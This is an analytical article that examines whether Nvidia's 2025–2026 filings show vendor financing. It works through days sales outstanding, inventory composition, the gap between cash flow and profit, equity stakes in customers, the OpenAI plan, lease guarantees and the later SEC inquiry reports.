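Nvidia's receivables rose by $5.6 billion during the quarter. Sales rose too, so days sales outstanding fell only slightly, from 54 days in July ($27.8 billion ÷ $46.7 billion × 91 days) to 53 in October. Customers were therefore paying about as quickly as before. In Nvidia's commentary on the results, Kress attributed the slight improvement to the timing of collections.

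Perera compared the 53 days with 46 and treated the extra week as a warning. At October's rate of sales, a week's revenue is about $4.4 billion, so a lasting change would matter. Nvidia answered in the memo that its average for fiscal 2020 to 2024 was 52 days, not 46. Its recent quarter-end figures also varied a lot; from October 2024 to October 2025, they work out at 46, 53, 46, 54 and 53 days. If large customers had stopped paying, unpaid bills would have accumulated and DSO would probably have kept rising. Shipping more in the last weeks of a quarter can also raise DSO.

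DSO can't show whether Nvidia is funding its customers' purchases, because a customer that pays on time with money from Nvidia has the same effect on DSO as one that pays on time from its own profits. DSO also covers only what direct customers owe, so a server maker could pay Nvidia promptly and still have trouble selling its servers.

### Were chips going unsold?

Inventory is a better place to look for trouble, because it grew much faster than sales. It had stood at $15.0 billion in July, so about half of the rise since January came in the latest quarter. Nvidia divides it by stage of production:

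| | January 2025 | October 2025 | Share of the rise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw materials | $3.4 billion | $4.2 billion | 8% |
| Unfinished goods | $3.4 billion | $8.7 billion | 55% |
| Finished goods | $3.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 37% |
| Total | $10.1 billion | $19.8 billion | 100% |

More than half of the increase in inventory was in products that Nvidia's suppliers were still making. This fits a company preparing for larger sales. Kress said Nvidia was securing parts that take a long time to obtain, meeting demand for Blackwell and preparing for later chips. But the increase doesn't prove that the demand would arrive, since Cisco also built up inventory because it expected to grow.

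The increase in finished goods is harder to explain, because they more than doubled in nine months while quarterly revenue rose by about 45%. Nvidia might have been holding complete systems to ship early in the next quarter, or it might have had trouble selling them.

The evidence available at the time favored the first explanation. Nvidia recorded only $378 million of inventory provisions in the quarter, less than 2% of its inventory. A company with a lot of unsellable chips would normally have to write off more. Nvidia also forecast another rise in revenue, which later reached $68.1 billion in the January quarter, above the forecast.

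Chips could still sit idle after Nvidia had sold them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in autumn 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked powered data-center space. Such chips are a reason to worry about future orders, but they are not evidence of false accounts, since they do not appear in Nvidia's inventory and their buyers may have paid for them in full.

### Why did cash fall short of profit?

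Nvidia's operations generated $8.2 billion less in cash than it reported in net income for the quarter. Most of the gap came from the same growth in receivables and inventory. Nvidia's cash-flow statement gives the steps:

| | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Net income | $31.9 billion |
| Add employee share pay, depreciation and other non-cash items | +$2.5 billion |
| Subtract gains on investments | −$1.4 billion |
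| Increase in receivables | −$5.6 billion |
| Increase in inventory | −$4.8 billion |
| Other changes in working balances | +$1.1 billion |
| Cash from operations | $23.8 billion |

(The amounts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

A sale made in October can raise October's profit but bring in cash only in December. Nvidia also pays for parts before it sells the product, and records their cost against profit only when the sale is made. A company that grows by 22% in one quarter will usually have both effects at once.

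Perera's essay gave operating cash flow as $14.5 billion and profit as $19.3 billion, but both amounts were wrong. The profit figure was from the same quarter a year earlier, and the cash figure matched neither quarter. The ratio of cash flow to profit was still nearly right, at 75% instead of 74%.

A ratio of 74% would be worrying if it lasted for years, but one quarter is weak evidence. Nvidia turned 58% of its profit into cash in the July 2025 quarter and about 146% in the quarter before that. Over the nine months to October, the figure was 86%. The question about cash is reasonable despite Perera's errors, but it can be answered fairly well from the correct accounts.

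### How much money went into customers?

Nvidia spent $3.7 billion on shares in private companies during the quarter, equal to 6.5% of its revenue. Even if every one of those companies had immediately spent all the money on Nvidia chips, 93.5% of the quarter's revenue would have come from somewhere else. Over nine months, the share purchases totaled $4.7 billion, or 3.2% of revenue.

Nvidia made much the same point in its memo, calling its strategic investments a small share of revenue. It added that the companies it invests in earn most of their revenue from outside customers. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a loss-making company can have thousands of outside customers and still need investors' money to pay for chips.

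The 6.5% also leaves out money from outside investors and lenders. A small investment from Nvidia may persuade lenders to put in much more. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia would contribute up to $2 billion to a $20 billion financing for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The money would buy Nvidia chips for xAI to rent. Most of it would come from outside investors, who could lose their money and presumably had their own reasons for taking the risk. But the sales connected with Nvidia's investment could be several times the size of the investment.

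Comparing the $3.7 billion with the increase in sales is a fairer test of whether Nvidia financed its own growth. Revenue was $21.9 billion higher than a year earlier, so the private-share purchases equaled about 17% of the growth. That is large enough to take seriously, but it is the most that could have come directly back to Nvidia as sales, and the actual amount was probably much lower.

### What would the OpenAI plan have changed?

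The critics had a stronger case about future sales. Nvidia's September 2025 plan to invest in OpenAI worked out at up to $10 billion per gigawatt. On the November earnings call, Huang estimated that each gigawatt of Grace Blackwell systems brings Nvidia about $30 billion of revenue.

On those figures, Nvidia's own money could have covered a third of its sales to the project. Across all 10 gigawatts, it would have invested $100 billion and received about $300 billion.

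Nvidia would have taken in more cash than it paid out under the arrangement. Its gross margin was about 73%, so chips that sold for $30 billion would have cost it roughly $8 billion to supply. After paying $10 billion for OpenAI shares, it would have had about $12 billion left from each gigawatt, before other expenses and taxes. Huang had earlier put the full cost of a gigawatt data center at $50 billion to $60 billion. Nvidia's investment would have covered about a fifth of that, and OpenAI would have needed much of the rest from others.

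How bad this looks depends mainly on what the OpenAI shares are worth. If they were worth $10 billion, Nvidia would have sold its chips at full price and separately made a fair investment. If they were worth nothing, Nvidia would have given a one-third discount while recording the whole $30 billion as revenue. To prevent this, US accounting rules require a seller to deduct from revenue any amount it overpays a customer for an asset. But shares in a private company have no daily market price, and the price set in a funding round that includes Nvidia is imperfect evidence of their value.

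At its maximum, the Anthropic agreement had a similar ratio for the first gigawatt. Nvidia had paid nothing under either plan by the end of October, so neither could have financed the sales the company had already reported.

### Was Nvidia already providing vendor financing?

Nvidia was probably financing its own sales on a small scale. During the quarter, it agreed to guarantee a partner's data-center lease. If the partner stopped paying, Nvidia could owe up to $860 million, a limit that falls as the partner pays its rent over five years. In return, the partner gave Nvidia warrants, which are rights to buy the partner's shares at a set price.

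Nvidia had some protection. The partner had put $470 million into escrow as security and had signed a contract to sell the data center's computing capacity. If these were not enough, Nvidia could take over the lease and use the building or sublet it. Nvidia considered the value of the guarantee insignificant.

Nvidia didn't name the partner or call it a customer. But a cloud company that needs Nvidia's help to rent a data center is very likely to fill it with Nvidia chips. Guaranteeing its lease is vendor financing in the ordinary sense. The memo's denial holds only because Nvidia said it did not *rely* on such financing, and the $860 million guarantee equaled 1.5% of one quarter's revenue.

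Nvidia's cloud contracts raise a larger question about whether it is financing its own sales. It had promised to pay cloud companies $26.0 billion over several years, up from $12.6 billion three months earlier. The same kinds of companies buy Nvidia's chips, so the rent Nvidia pays can return to it as payment for hardware. A long contract with Nvidia can also help a young cloud company borrow.

Nvidia said it would use the capacity for research and for DGX Cloud, its own cloud service. That is believable, given that it expected to pay $6 billion in fiscal 2027 and was already spending $4.7 billion a quarter on research and development. But some contracts may also have protected the cloud companies against unsold capacity. In September 2025, the neocloud CoreWeave disclosed an order initially worth $6.3 billion under which Nvidia must buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. Nvidia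 doesn't disclose how much of the $26.0 billion is for computing it needs and how much is for computing it agreed to buy to support a customer.

Nvidia attributed a "meaningful" amount of revenue to an unnamed AI company, almost certainly OpenAI. This is stronger evidence that Nvidia depends on OpenAI than that it finances its own sales, because OpenAI had raised most of its money from other investors. But if Nvidia later invested heavily in OpenAI, it would be supporting a source of revenue whose size it had not disclosed.

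### Did later filings support the critics?

Nvidia's 10-Q for the quarter to 26 July 2026 is a good test, because nine months after October 2025 is long enough for unpaid bills and unsellable stock to show up. The figures below come from that filing and the October 2025 one.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quarterly revenue | $57.0 billion | $96.2 billion |
| Receivables | $33.4 billion | $63.1 billion |
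| DSO | 53 days | 60 days |
| Inventory | $19.8 billion | $31.6 billion |
| Finished goods | $6.8 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Stakes in other companies | $12.1 billion | $98.9 billion |
| Maximum under data-center lease guarantees | $0.9 billion | $3.5 billion |

By July, the worry about unsold chips had faded. Nvidia held almost the same amount of finished goods as in October, although its revenue was 69% higher. Those goods equaled about 26 days of product costs, down from about 41 in October. Most of the new inventory was raw materials and unfinished goods.

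Receivables had become a little more worrying. Customers owed $63.1 billion, about $7 billion more than if they had still been paying in 53 days. Nvidia wrote that payment is generally due shortly after delivery, but that it had given some buyers between 90 days and a year to help them with large data-center projects. These buyers had investment-grade credit ratings, so they will probably pay. Still, letting a customer pay up to a year later is a loan from the seller, a form of vendor financing, and Nvidia now openly described the practice.

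Operating cash flow also fell further behind profit. In the six months to July, net income was $118.0 billion and operating cash flow was $74.4 billion. Pre-tax profit included $23.7 billion of paper gains on shares, and a rise in receivables reduced cash flow by $24.6 billion.

Customer funding changed much more. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on other companies' shares in those six months, or 24% of its revenue. Osmonbekov's nine-month total of $58.1 billion implies that Nvidia spent about $15.7 billion more in the October 2026 quarter, or 14% of that quarter's revenue. The share had fallen but was still about twice the 6.5% of a year earlier. Not all of this money went to customers, and the $98.9 billion of holdings includes Intel shares and large paper gains as well as stakes in AI developers.

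Nvidia had also begun financing data centers. By July it had $3.3 billion in "infrastructure financiers", some of them variable interest entities, which are businesses where voting shares alone don't determine who has control or bears the risks. Nvidia judged that it didn't control these entities, so it kept their debts off its balance sheet, and it put its maximum loss on them at $4.7 billion. Nvidia disclosed these entities, whereas Enron hid its debts, but they made the distinction Nvidia had drawn in its memo somewhat less clear.

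Nvidia's cloud contracts had also changed. In July, it listed $29 billion of cloud agreements to support its own research. Separately, among arrangements to help selected customers secure data-center space, power and capacity, it listed "AI cloud agreements" with at least $27 billion due by the end of fiscal 2031. Nvidia had now made explicit that some of its cloud spending was meant to help customers, which a skeptic could only have guessed a year earlier.

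The later Ohio lease guarantee, at up to $105 billion, is about 120 times the size of the one in the October 2025 filing. Nvidia had not yet had to pay under any guarantee, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low, since a guarantor usually has to pay only when its customer is already in trouble. Nvidia might then simultaneously lose future sales, the value of its shares in the customer and money on the guarantee.

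Burry's Cisco comparison also looks stronger because Nvidia's supply commitments grew, leaving it with much more to lose if AI companies stopped expanding. The commitments were $50.3 billion in October 2025, or about ten months of product costs at that quarter's rate. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion during the October 2026 quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is more than three years of product costs at the latest rate. However, Nvidia can change some of the agreements, and it still earned $65.3 billion of net income in the October 2026 quarter.

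*With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette* (Estrada, 2026) cites reports that in spring 2026 Kress questioned how Nvidia chose the AI startups whose loans it backed and how it valued the guarantees. The startups used the loans to buy Nvidia chips. Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada that such support makes it harder to judge how much demand there would be without it. On the November 2026 earnings call, Kress promised to be "disciplined and selective" about further support.

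US media report that the SEC is also investigating Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). Some public questions about Nvidia's disclosures concern its switch to reporting sales by the location of customers' headquarters, which removed Singapore from its list of regions. The reports do not establish whether the SEC is examining that change, customer financing or something else, so the inquiry is not yet evidence for either of the critics' charges.
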